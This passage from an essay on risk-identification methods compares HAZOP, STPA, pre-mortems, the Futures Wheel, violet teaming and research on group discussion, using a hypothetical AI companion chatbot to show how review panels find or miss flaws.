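| Catastrophic | Over 1 million | $100 billion or more |

Saeri and colleagues' survey has no level that fits a loss of $50 billion. They originally set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a trial with six experts, partly because estimates suggested that some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. They didn't add a level to fill the gap because they decided it would make the survey harder without much gain in precision. One expert asked in a comment which level to choose for losses in the gap, and experts may well have made different choices.

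The dollar amount that corresponds to one death also changes from level to level. It is about $1 million at the top of "substantial", $10,000 at the top of "severe" and $100,000 at the bottom of "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues admit that the levels may not be equivalent across types of harm. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which the rubric groups with a million deaths, might be closer to 100 million deaths.

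Financial losses can therefore reach the top level without a dramatic event. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole benefited. Another wrote that AI-enabled financial scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, or more than $100 billion over the survey's five years. A third asked whether harm meant the total damage or the difference from a world without AI, giving the example of a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, so that they miss out on transplants. The formula is harmful compared with a perfect test, but perhaps not compared with an expensive test that those patients would never have received.

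MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the survey, leads with the finding about 18 of 24 risks. Readers may take "catastrophic" to mean a million deaths, while some of the experts were counting fraud losses. According to the paper, small changes to the rubric could move individual risks across the 10% line. The figure is better evidence that the experts were worried about many risks than that each of 18 separate disasters is that likely.

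### One label for each risk

Many flaws fit more than one category. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that helping someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". They write in their supplementary materials that the taxonomy was designed so that categories would not overlap, but in a footnote to the paper they write that the taxonomy's creators put each risk in the most relevant category without treating the categories as mutually exclusive.

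Splitting a risk into two overlapping categories can distort a ranking by making each one look less important, even though experts are just as worried. About 27% of experts chose weapons and cyberattacks as a top concern, and 22% chose dangerous capabilities. If the two had been one category, between 27% and 48% would have chosen it, depending on how many people had picked both.

Some experts questioned whether certain categories were separate risks. One argued that a lack of transparency does no harm by itself and matters only because it allows other harms. Another described interactions between multiple AI agents as a catalyst for other risks. An expert who thinks this way may give the category a low score while believing that the underlying flaw is serious. The flaw then appears minor in its own category, and its effects are counted under others.

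### Open and fixed briefs

Saeri and colleagues had good reasons to use a fixed list despite these problems. They wanted to compare risks, which requires everyone to rate the same ones, and a finer list would have been exhausting to rate. A list also reminds people of risks that they can recognise but might not think of on their own, which seemed to be true of many of the experts in Field's survey.

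An open brief lets testers report flaws that the organisers didn't expect, but the reports are uneven. One tester may describe a vague unease, while another lists 30 versions of the same insult. If a report doesn't mention a flaw, nobody can tell whether the tester checked for it.

No experiment seems to have compared how many flaws people find with open and fixed briefs. The simulation's mixed results for broad and narrow instructions are the closest evidence, and they concern success rates with an AI attacker. The coverage formula can at least show what the choice depends on. Imagine ten flaws, seven of which fit a list of categories. A reviewer with the list finds each of those seven with probability 0.6 and each of the other three with probability 0.05. A reviewer with an open brief finds any flaw with probability 0.25. (These numbers are invented.)

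| Panel | Listed flaws found (of 7) | Unlisted flaws found (of 3) | All flaws found (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, fixed brief | 4.2 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| One reviewer, open brief | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Five reviewers, fixed brief | 6.9 | 0.7 | 7.6 |
| Five reviewers, open brief | 5.3 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Three fixed, two open | 6.7 | 1.6 | 8.3 |

A single reviewer does much better with the list than with an open brief. Five reviewers do equally well with either, because those using the list keep returning to flaws that a colleague has already found. Giving some reviewers the list and others an open brief works better than giving everyone the same brief, for the same reason that a mix of engineers and clinicians did better. If the list covered nearly every flaw, or if reviewers with an open brief found very little, the list would work best at any panel size.

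An organisation that can't divide its panel could ask everyone for their own ideas first and show them the list afterwards. Safety engineers compromise by using guide words, which suggest kinds of deviation without naming particular flaws. The organisation could also let people attach several labels to a finding, offer an "other" category that accepts a score, and keep each finding's original wording next to its label. Someone who later suspects that "user satisfaction" was the wrong label for a user's panic could then read what the user wrote.

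The right amount of openness depends on the purpose. A regulator comparing ten medical chatbots needs the same categories for all ten, even if those categories fit some of the chatbots badly. A company about to release a new kind of product has more reason to favor openness, because it has nothing to compare the product with yet and its existing categories come from products that may have failed in other ways.

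## Search procedures borrowed from safety engineering and foresight

Reviewers with an open brief still have to decide where to look, and they may keep returning to the parts of a system they know best. Safety engineers and futurists have devised procedures that give a group something specific to examine next. HAZOP, STPA, the pre-mortem and the Futures Wheel would each lead a panel to different flaws in the companion chatbot. (Engineers call most of what they find "hazards". They use the word for lasting conditions as well as events, so many of their hazards are flaws in the sense used here.)

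### HAZOP

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team imagines how each part of a system could depart from its intended behaviour. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers traces the method to 1963, when three people from the British chemical company ICI met regularly over several months. Haugen and Rausand write in *Risk Assessment* that engineers later extended it to complex operations and software.

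1. The team divides the system into parts and writes down what each part should do.
2. It combines each part with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". In a chemical plant, "more" and "flow into the tank" suggest an overflow.
3. For each deviation that makes sense, it looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards.
4. It records any hazard that the safeguards don't cover and gives someone the job of dealing with it.

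A HAZOP of the companion chatbot might include these entries:

| Part | Guide word | Deviation | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening conversation | More | The user talks for four hours instead of half an hour | The user loses sleep and sees less of friends |
| Memory of earlier chats | Less | The chatbot forgets a death the user told it about | The user feels abandoned |
| Personality after an update | Other than | The tone changes overnight | The user panics |
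| Access to the service | No | The servers fail for a day | A dependent user has nobody else to talk to |

Ten parts and seven guide words give 70 combinations. At five minutes each, the team would need almost six hours.

HAZOP tends to reveal departures from the designers' intentions, including dull ones that nobody would raise in an open discussion, but it tends to miss flaws in the intentions themselves. If the company wants users to return every evening, a user who does so doesn't count as a deviation, even if that user has stopped seeing friends. Teams can also easily miss flaws that involve several parts, as Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, warns. A good memory, a warm tone and nightly notifications might each look harmless, but together they could make a chatbot hard to stop using.

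According to guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, a HAZOP's success depends on how well the leader facilitates and what the team knows. The Ministry adds that the method suits process hazards best and needs changes for other kinds. The guide word "more" will lead almost any team to consider four-hour conversations with an AI, but someone present has to recognise them as a problem rather than a sign that the product is popular.

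### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, starts from the idea that accidents can happen even when every part works, because whoever controls the system acts on wrong or missing information. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed it. The team first agrees on the losses it wants to prevent, such as a user becoming isolated. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls the system, what each controller does and what feedback each receives. The company controls the chatbot through training and updates, for instance, and the chatbot influences the user through its replies. The team then checks each control action for four ways in which it could be unsafe:

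- The controller fails to act. The chatbot never encourages a lonely user to call a friend.
- The controller acts when it shouldn't. The chatbot pleads with the user to stay after the user says goodnight.
- The action comes at the wrong time. The company announces a change of personality the day after making it.
- The action stops too soon or goes on too long. The chatbot suggests a break once and never again.

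Finally, the team works out why each of these could happen. For example, the company may see conversation lengths and user ratings but not the friendships that users have let lapse, so a dependent user looks the same as a satisfied one. The product managers who filed a user's panic under "user satisfaction" made this mistake, and an STPA diagram could have shown them what information they lacked.

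STPA is therefore good at revealing flaws in supervision. It tends to miss losses left off the initial list and effects on people left out of the diagram, such as a user's children. It also depends on someone present knowing how the company really makes decisions. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from other industries and encouraged developers of advanced AI to use STPA. They class it as a way to analyse risks rather than identify them, though a team working out why a control could fail may well find a flaw that nobody had listed.

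### The pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the technique in a 2007 article, and Collins's *The premortem* describes his procedure. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Members each write down reasons for the failure, including any they would normally leave out to be polite. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan.

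The companion chatbot's developers might hear that the company had to withdraw it a year after launch. One might write that private conversations leaked, and another that a user came to harm after a rushed update.

A pre-mortem tends to reveal what insiders already know or suspect but haven't mentioned. In one of Klein's examples, a previously silent team member pointed out that software for planning air campaigns would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The technique depends on someone in the room having such knowledge and feeling safe enough to share it.

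Announcing to a panel that the product has failed tends to hide harm that accompanies commercial success. If a chatbot earns record profits while its users grow more isolated, the developers may never think of that as failure. The leader could instead announce that the company is thriving while its users are worse off, but would already have to suspect the flaw.

People who imagine failure may also overlook their own part in it. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three experiments and a pilot in which a total of 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made them less confident, especially compared with imagining success, but they also blamed more of the outcome on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They worked alone on their own goals, and colleagues might be quicker to point out each other's mistakes.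 Still, a team of developers could easily fill its list with outside causes, such as hostile journalists and unstable users, and leave out that it had trained the chatbot to prolong conversations.

### The 30% claim

Advocates of the pre-mortem often cite a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on what they called prospective hindsight. According to Collins, people gave about 30% more reasons for an outcome when they imagined it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. The experimenters did not assess the quality of the reasons.

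Klein's 2007 article nevertheless states that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". This equates a longer list of reasons with a more accurate one. Someone who gives 13 reasons instead of ten may have added three real dangers, three far-fetched ones or rewordings of dangers already on the list.

Collins describes a later experiment that is better evidence for the technique. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team learned either brainstorming or the pre-mortem, then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Senior academics scored the results blind. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding serious, hard-to-predict risks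 that the people running the real project had missed. With 101 people, there were only 17 to 25 teams, and all of them worked on the same scenario, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Other studies measured confidence instead of risks. Collins reports that when 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown, a pre-mortem lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, also found a drop among 53 students assessing a university's response to a security breach. In a second experiment with 43 students, the drop was about the same for people working alone and in groups. Lower confidence may make a team more willing to look for flaws, but a team can lose confidence without finding any.

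### The Futures Wheel

The futurist Jerome Glenn devised the Futures Wheel in the early 1970s. Participants write a change in the middle of a sheet of paper and its direct consequences in a ring around it. They add the consequences of those consequences in a second ring, and usually continue to a third.

For the companion chatbot, the centre might read "Millions of people talk to an AI companion every evening". The first ring could include that these users spend fewer evenings with friends. The second ring could add that those friends, some of whom have never used a companion, become lonelier. None of the other three procedures would lead a team so directly to people who don't use the product.

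Participants using the wheel tend to find slow and indirect effects, including those of a system that works as its designers intended. They tend to miss technical faults, because they start from ordinary use and have no reason to think about a loophole that exposes private chats. The method depends on their knowing enough about the users' lives to tell a likely consequence from an imaginary one.

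This gets harder with each ring. If participants add three consequences to every entry, they will have 39 by the third ring. If each link has a 50% chance of being right, an entry in the third ring has about a 13% chance. Someone then has to check a long list of mostly false alarms, or drop the outer rings and perhaps miss a real flaw.

Researchers have tried the futures wheel with AI-generated starting ideas, but nobody seems to have compared the wheels that different teams produce from the same starting point.

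### Fairness hazard analysis in two organisations

Teams that examine AI and the work around it have recently started using several of these ideas. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) adapts an early-stage method of hazard analysis to search for unfairness. It tests the method on recruitment at a manufacturer with about 2,000 staff and a university school with about 150, both of which used generative AI for some recruitment tasks.

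One director at the manufacturer and two human resources staff at the school described how recruitment worked. The researchers drew each process as a diagram and had the staff check a written description of it. Two researchers, one of whom had led the development of the method, then marked possible sources of unfairness on printed copies. They worked separately and then combined their lists, which gave 15 hazards for the manufacturer and 14 for the school. One hazard at the school was that staff could use a language model to write interview questions, so a candidate who had practised with the same model might have an advantage.

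The researchers took their prompts from a published list of causes of unfairness in software, such as historical data and developers' assumptions. They found the list useful but incomplete, and concluded that such frameworks can't replace detailed knowledge of the process. The school's staff supplied some of that knowledge when they saw the results. The researchers had written that nobody was responsible for checking that recruiters followed the procedure. One staff member replied that they were in charge of the whole process for professorships, which nobody could complete without the required signatures. The staff also raised a concern the researchers had missed, about informal and exceptional cases that fell outside the official process and therefore outside the diagram.

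The same would probably happen with the companion chatbot. A list of known harms could prompt a panel to consider emotional dependence, but the panel might need someone from the team that writes the notifications to explain how the company encourages it.

The study is small, with three practitioners, two organisations and one kind of process. The manufacturer's director thought the researchers had missed nothing important, but that feedback session took 30 minutes, compared with two hours at the school. No job candidates took part. Broccia and colleagues also write that a team's composition affects which hazards it can find. That is plausible, but the study had no second team for comparison, because the same two people analysed both organisations.

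Marking the diagrams by hand unexpectedly let the researchers see which areas had few marks and go back to them. A HAZOP team could do the same with its table, although an empty area may have no flaws.

### A violet-teaming workshop

People can also leave flaws unmentioned because they like the technology and don't want to give anyone a reason to abandon it. Violet teaming may reduce this reluctance. It combines a red team's search for weaknesses with a blue team's work on defences, and also considers the people and institutions around the system. In *Violet Teaming in Practice*, Batalis, Connors and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe was the first practical trial, a workshop on AI for detecting disease outbreaks.

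The organisers put experts into groups of four or five and tried to include someone from each of four fields: biological surveillance, technology, policy and security. Each group worked on the same imaginary AI tool for three sessions of about an hour. Members first played government advisers choosing a useful capability, then attackers looking for ways to misuse it, and finally officials who had to introduce it safely.

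The organisers announced all three sessions at the start and found that people discussed misuse more candidly when they knew they would later have a chance to solve the problems. A similar announcement might help the companion's product managers admit that some users can't stop talking to it, if they expect to spend the next hour on remedies rather than on defending the product.

By playing attackers, the groups also found that their imaginary tools would have made an attacker's plan slower and more complicated. They saw a more realistic danger in someone corrupting the data to create false alarms, which could distract officials from a real attack. A panel that had listed only the main fear in public debate, that AI would help people design dangerous pathogens, would have misidentified the flaw.

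This is weak evidence for the method. There was only one workshop, with no comparison group, and Batalis and colleagues don't state how many people attended. The observations come from the organisers, who also moderated the discussions. To test the effect of the announcement, the organisers could tell only half the groups about the final session and count the kinds of misuse each group raised.

The focus on solutions could also discourage participants from objecting to the tool itself. The final session started from the assumption that the government would introduce the tool, so a participant who thought that nobody should build it had no obvious place to say so. Batalis and colleagues regard this focus as an advantage, and suggest using the method mainly for technologies that are in demand whatever their risks. The method would suit a decision about how to improve the companion chatbot better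 than a decision about whether to sell it to teenagers.

### How far different teams agree

If the procedure largely determined which hazards a team found, different teams using it on the same system would produce similar lists. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006) could check this in *Measuring Hazard Identification* because the UK Ministry of Defence had paid two companies to develop competing proposals for the same equipment, which it would mount on a land vehicle. Both companies used HAZOP, checklists and their experience of similar projects. Their safety engineers had comparable qualifications, and the teams spent 344 and 350 hours on three related safety tasks.

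An independent auditor compared the companies' hazards midway through the project, and another did so at the end without seeing the earlier result. The table also includes the separate lists of Broccia and colleagues' two analysts. Its estimates of the total number of hazards come from the capture-recapture formula, in which a large overlap between lists suggests that few hazards remain to be found.

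| Search | Shorter list | Longer list | On both lists | Different hazards found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military equipment, midway | 33 | 45 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| Military equipment, end | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |
| Recruitment, manufacturer | 9 | 13 | 7 | 15 | 16.7 |
| Recruitment, school | 9 | 11 | 6 | 14 | 16.5 |

The two companies shared 39% of their hazards midway and 76% at the end, while the two analysts shared 47% and 43%. In Hertzum and Jacobsen's review, average agreement between usability evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%, so trained people following a strict procedure may agree somewhat more, though the tasks are very different.

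Some of the companies' disagreements came from differences in their designs, but others look like oversights. For example, only one company listed excessive vibration, and only the other listed inadequate ventilation. The improvement by the end could reflect months of further work, or the second auditor may have been more willing to treat two descriptions as the same hazard. The companies gave the same severity rating to 23 of the 35 hazards they both listed, but for two of the other 12, one company rated the hazard negligible and the other rated it catastrophic.

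The estimate of 46.9 suggests that the companies together had missed only one hazard. That estimate is probably too low, because both teams worked from the same requirements, followed the same safety standard and used similar methods, so they may have missed the same hazards. At the school, the formula suggested that two or three hazards remained, but it could not have shown that the diagram left out the informal cases.

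Caseley and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments by Suokas. HAZOP found 89% of the hazards of the type it is meant to find, but only 71% of those that appeared in accident reports. In one case, the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards. *PHAs at Identical Plants* (2019) compares HAZOPs of two industrial processes that companies ran at several sites each. A given hazard was as likely to be recognised at only one site as at all of them.

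There is less evidence about STPA. McCormack, Read and Hulme compared four methods in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, and STPA found the largest share of the risks identified in a benchmark analysis. But a different analyst used each method, and only once, so STPA's result may be due to the analyst's skill.

Dallat and Salmon tested a related method, Net-HARMS, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*. Individuals performed poorly with it, but their combined results were significantly closer to the experts' reference list. When an expert reviewed the participants' false alarms, some looked like credible risks, so the reference list may have been incomplete too.

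### Whether procedure can make up for a narrow panel

To find a flaw, a reviewer has to examine the relevant part of the system and then recognise that something is wrong with it. A search procedure mostly makes the examination more likely. In the earlier example of a medical chatbot, each engineer had a 5% chance of finding a given social flaw. The chance could be that low because engineers rarely examine the relevant part of the system, or because they examine it but rarely recognise the flaw.

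Suppose that an engineer considers how frightened patients read the warnings only 10% of the time, but would then notice the flaw half the time. If a procedure makes every engineer consider it, each one's chance rises from 5% to 50%, and the chance that a panel of five finds the flaw rises from 23% to 97%. Now suppose that the engineers always read the warnings, but notice the flaw only 5% of the time because they don't know how frightened people read. The procedure then changes nothing, and replacing two of them with clinicians would help far more. (These are again invented numbers.)

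Real panels probably have both problems. The torpedo experiment suggests that a procedure can help people use knowledge they already have, since participants were randomly assigned to teams that used different techniques. The companies that missed vibration or ventilation must also have employed people who would have recognised either hazard if they had thought of it.

A study of geologists illustrates the other problem. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (Whitehead and Curtis, 2022) describes how Bond and colleagues showed an artificial image of underground rock to 412 people, from master's students to experts with over 15 years' experience. Only 21% identified the correct type of geological setting, and most specialists tended to see what they specialised in. A doctoral student who studied salt formations, for example, saw a body of salt. The participants received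 none of the background information they would normally have, so errors may be less common in practice. All of them were already looking at the right place, so a guide word would only have directed them to it again.

More information doesn't always correct a first impression either. In another study that Whitehead and Curtis describe, six experts marked the top of an oil and gas reservoir, then received a large amount of new data. They barely changed their answers, and two changed nothing. Similarly, a panel of engineers that has decided long conversations show satisfaction might barely change its view after a later report about lonely users.

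No experiment seems to have varied both the procedure and the mix of people, so their effects on a search for AI flaws can't be compared directly. The existing evidence suggests that a procedure can partly make up for a narrow panel when the members would recognise the flaw once they looked, but not when they lack the knowledge to recognise it. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to use several techniques instead of one. This should help a panel look in more places, because a Futures Wheel can reveal flaws in a designer's intentions that a HAZOP tends to hide. It does little to fill gaps in the panel's knowledge if the same five engineers use both techniques.

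A narrow panel can still use a procedure to find out whom else it needs to consult. If none of the engineers know how talking to an AI for four hours a night affects a lonely person, they can mark that row of the HAZOP table as unanswered and ask a psychologist and some users. But this only works if they realise that they don't know. Engineers who assume that long conversations mean happy users will write "no harm" and move on.

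## How talking in a group suppresses or spreads information

A panel can fail to report a flaw that one of its members has noticed. When engineers invite a psychologist to discuss lonely users, whether they learn what the psychologist knows depends on who gets to speak, what the others already believe, and how they treat someone who disagrees.

Most experiments on group discussion asked people to choose between options or estimate a number, whereas a panel looking for flaws can combine everyone's suggestions. Brainstorming experiments are more like this task because they count the ideas people produce, but their topics rarely have right answers, so they can't show how many real flaws a group would miss.

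### Facts that only one person knows

A hidden profile is a task in which a group can find the best answer only by pooling facts that individual members hold alone. For example, on a panel of four people examining the companion chatbot, an engineer might know that its training rewarded long conversations. A support worker might have read messages from users who missed work after talking to it all night, and an analyst might have noticed that many heavy users delete their accounts and return within days. Each fact has an innocent explanation, but together they suggest that some users have become dependent on the chatbot.

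Suppose that anyone who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. If all four people know it, the chance that at least one of them brings it up is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If only one person knows it, the chance is 30%. The chance that all three private facts come up is 0.3³, or about 3%, compared with 44% if everyone had known all three. (The 30% is invented, and the calculation assumes that mentioning one fact doesn't prompt anyone to mention another.)

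Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups overcome this problem. Students read about three fictional candidates for student body president, then met in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A was the best, with eight strengths and four weaknesses. B and C had four of each. In some groups, every member read everything. In others, all four members read about A's weaknesses, but each of A's strengths appeared in only one member's description, though the group as a whole still had all the facts.

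| What members read | Members who preferred A before talking | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 83% of 18 |
| Partial descriptions that made B look best | 25% | 24% of 21 |
| Partial descriptions that made B look best to half the group and C to the other half | 21% | 12% of 17 |

The researchers had warned the students that other members might have different information, so a warning alone is a poor remedy. Only seven of the 38 groups with partial descriptions chose A, and all seven happened to start with at least two members who preferred A. Stasser and Titus had expected groups split between B and C to share more of what they knew, but these groups, in which few members had a reason to argue for A, did no better.

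At the invented 30% rate, a discussion can mislead people even if nobody is biased. In the groups where B looked best, everyone knew B's strengths, but each of B's weaknesses was known to only one person. Members would hear an average of 2.4 strengths and 3.0 weaknesses for A, compared with 3.0 strengths and 1.2 weaknesses for B. Someone who simply counted these points would choose B.

Real discussions may be worse, because people also tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer. After talking, students who had read partial descriptions remembered more of the winner's strengths than before, but not significantly more of the winner's weaknesses, even though their colleagues could have told them about those.

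People may miss the right answer even after hearing every fact. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave people partial information about job candidates, then a record of a discussion in which every fact came up. When the partial information had pointed to the wrong candidate, most people still failed to identify the right one. In a further experiment, the researchers traced this to how people judged new information in light of their existing preference. A product manager who thinks long conversations show satisfaction might similarly read the support worker's messages and decide those users are unusual.

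Memory is another explanation. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, group members had the same goals and were paid for good choices, but most groups still chose the inferior option. Members usually corrected each other's mistakes about facts everyone had read, but nobody could correct a mistake about a fact only one person had read. Stasser and Titus had also collected the descriptions before the discussion, so their students spoke from memory. People who bring their notes to a risk workshop may do better than either experiment suggests.

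All three experiments concern choices, but a flaw that one person can recognise alone doesn't have to beat another candidate. That person only has to mention it once. Hidden profiles are a more serious problem for flaws that nobody can recognise without combining several people's facts. They could also lead a panel to describe a flaw wrongly, for example if it has heard about the long conversations but not the missed work.

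One remedy is to assign expert roles. The chair announces what each member knows most about, then asks everyone to report on their own subject before anyone gives an opinion. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum tested the announcement in 1995 with groups of three trying to solve a fictional murder. Groups discussed more of their private clues when everyone knew which member had extra information about which suspect, but not when each member knew only about their own. A job title may not tell a panel much, so the chair might introduce the support worker as the person who reads users' complaints every day.

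### Waiting for a turn

Brainstorming became popular partly because Alex Osborn claimed in 1957 that people think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. A year later, Taylor, Berry and Block compared real groups with nominal groups, in which people work separately and a researcher combines their lists, counting duplicates once. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) counted 22 such experiments. Nominal groups did better in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

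The main cause seems to be production blocking, the loss of ideas because only one person can talk at a time. Diehl and Stroebe isolated it by making people in separate rooms take turns talking. They asked 60 psychology students, in groups of four, to spend 15 minutes suggesting ways to reduce unemployment. Some students had lights that showed when other group members were talking, and could speak only when those lights were off.

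| How the four people worked | Average number of different ideas |
|---|---|
| Together around a table | 56 |
| In separate rooms, taking turns and hearing one another | 38 |
| In separate rooms, taking turns without hearing one another | 46 |
| In separate rooms with the lights on, speaking whenever they liked | 103 |
| Alone, with no lights | 106 |

There were only three groups of four in each condition, but the effect of taking turns was large enough to be clear. It appeared even when people couldn't hear the others, so distraction by their ideas can't be the whole explanation. The groups weren't short of time either, since people around the table talked for only 73% of the session. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that someone holding an idea in memory until the others finish may be unable to develop a new one. People in a group may also feel less pressure to fill a silence.

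An organiser can avoid the waiting by having everyone write silently before anyone speaks. In a common version, the nominal group technique, members write their own lists, take turns reading out one item each, and discuss the items only after all of them are on the board. The pre-mortem uses much the same procedure. Diehl and Stroebe recommend that people develop ideas alone and then evaluate them together, but they did not test that whole sequence.

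Other evidence supports the writing step. Diehl and Stroebe describe an experiment by Street in which groups of three produced more ideas when members wrote down their own than when they dictated them to a recorder. Many risk workshops have a single note-taker and could easily have members write down their own ideas instead. Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991), in their review *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, found that groups lost more ideas when members spoke them aloud than when they wrote them down, and that larger groups lost more than smaller ones.

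A longer list contains more bad ideas as well as more good ones. In another of Diehl and Stroebe's experiments, teenagers discussed relations between Germans and foreign workers. When the researchers said they would compare individuals' output, nominal groups produced 84 ideas, of which judges rated about 13 as good. Real groups produced 32, of which three were good. The average quality of the ideas was about the same. A panel whose members write before they talk can therefore expect to find more flaws and to spend longer checking false alarms.

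Talking may still add something to a search for flaws. The students in these experiments probably knew similar things about unemployment, so they had little to learn from one another. An engineer who hears a clinician describe a strange answer might realise what caused it and where else to look. *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity* discusses electronic brainstorming as a way to keep this benefit, because people can type at the same time and still read one another's ideas. But Stroebe and Diehl concluded in a later review that even the most successful remedies had only brought group members up to the level they would have reached alone. They also describe an "illusion of group effectivity", which may explain why people still believe meetings are a good way to generate ideas.

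A group can still reject an unusual suggestion in discussion, even if its members write down their ideas first. Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel (2014), in *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, report that people selecting from a list of ideas prefer feasible ones to original ones. If the same is true of flaws, a panel may list an unfamiliar flaw and then discard it in favour of a familiar one.

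### Fear of judgement

Some people think of a flaw but don't mention it because they are afraid of looking foolish. Diehl and Stroebe tested the effect of this fear on 36 students working alone. They told some that judges behind a one-way mirror would rate their ideas, and others that psychology classes would watch a video of the session. Both groups averaged about 26 ideas per topic, compared with 47 for students who heard neither warning. The drop was not significantly larger on controversial topics, which surprised the researchers.

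Yet fear did not explain why real groups produced less than nominal ones. When Diehl and Stroebe added the same threats to both, the gap did not shrink significantly. The experiment had only 16 groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The members had also been told not to criticise one another, an instruction that a company's employees might not trust if their manager is in the room.

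The threat reduced the number of ideas mainly when people expected individual assessment. In that condition, the average for nominal groups fell from 102 ideas to 66. When people expected the researchers to assess only the combined list, it fell from 82 to 78. An organiser could therefore collect written lists without names and tell the panel that nobody will grade individual suggestions.

Removing names may make people work less hard, because nobody can tell who contributed. In the experiment with teenagers, nominal groups produced 84 ideas under individual assessment and 65 under collective assessment. Diehl and Stroebe reconcile the two results by pointing out that the teenagers thought the researchers wanted a large number of ideas, whereas the judges and the video made students worry about quality. This suggests that an organiser could track how many flaws each person submits, as long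 as people know that wrong suggestions won't count against them.

People can also hold back when they think others in the group are experts. Diehl and Stroebe describe an experiment by Collaros and Anderson in which people produced the fewest ideas, and felt most reluctant to speak, when they believed that everyone else in the group had done such work before. They may have been afraid of the experts or assumed that the experts didn't need their help. A patient on a panel of engineers could easily hold back for both reasons.

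People might feel less unnecessary if they have separate responsibilities. In research by Harkins and Petty, people listed more uses for an object when they thought each group member had a different object. A panel could ask the patient to examine the warnings while the engineers examine the software, then have them swap so that more than one kind of reviewer checks each part.

### Deference and groupthink

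People may also stay silent out of deference to a manager or to the group's apparent opinion. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the term "groupthink" in 1971 for a desire for agreement so strong that members of a close-knit group dismiss realistic but unpopular views. According to *Partisan Confidence Model for Group Polarization* (2021), Janis thought groupthink required conditions such as isolation from outside opinion and a leader who takes sides.

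Wang and Wagner (2018), in *On groupthink in safety analysis*, looked for groupthink in industry among engineers and managers who meet to work out how a product could cause an accident. Tuma and Van Der Lee cite evidence of groupthink in such sessions as a sign that some participants don't contribute what they know. They add that researchers don't yet understand which factors affect the technical quality of the analysis.

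In a companion study, *Communication channels in safety analysis*, Wang, Graziotin and colleagues (2018) surveyed 39 people and interviewed 21 at companies that make safety-critical systems. The ten main challenges they report include "unwillingness to communicate (groupthink)", confidentiality, scattered information, and misunderstandings between developers and safety analysts. Such accounts can show that silence is a familiar problem, but not how many hazards people missed because of it.

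That label also covers cases that may need different remedies. An engineer who privately agrees with the group has nothing to reveal. One who disagrees but is afraid of the manager might speak up in an anonymous survey, and one who is unsure whether the information is confidential may only need permission to share it.

The theory of groupthink has weak support. Janis relied on case histories, such as the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, rather than experiments. The management scholar Ramon Aldag objected in The Psychologist in 2022 that people teach the theory as fact, and noted at least four views of what "groupthink" means. The University of Alberta's *Team, Group, & Organizational Factors*, a lecture outline, adds that the histories depend on fallible memory and that groupthink has appeared before good decisions as well as bad ones. Under a competing "ubiquity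 model", groupthink doesn't require Janis's conditions. If so, a panel of strangers with a neutral chair could still fall into groupthink.

An organiser can worry about deference without accepting the whole theory. Janis's suggested remedies include inviting outside experts to challenge the group and holding a "second chance" meeting where members can express remaining doubts. In *An Explorative Study of Nuclear Operators' Perception of Groupthink*, Kaarstad, Mc Donald and Odéen (2024) consider an independent adviser to the crew as a similar safeguard for nuclear control rooms. Their study concerns what operators think about groupthink, so it can't show whether an adviser prevents accidents.

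Another of Janis's remedies is to appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the group whatever their own opinion. Genuine disagreement appears to work better. In experiments published in 2001, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that groups produced more ideas, and more original ones, when a member really held a minority view than when someone was assigned to argue for it. People can more easily dismiss objections from a devil's advocate, and after hearing them may feel that they have considered the other side.

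A devil's advocate may also lack the relevant facts. If the companion's developers ask an engineer to argue that the product harms people, the engineer can only guess at what the support worker has read. It would be better to invite the support worker and make sure their manager doesn't punish them for an unwelcome answer. But a panel can't always find someone who sincerely disagrees, particularly if its organisers recruited people with similar views. In that case, an appointed critic is probably better than none.

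### Anonymous rounds

The Delphi method removes the meeting altogether:

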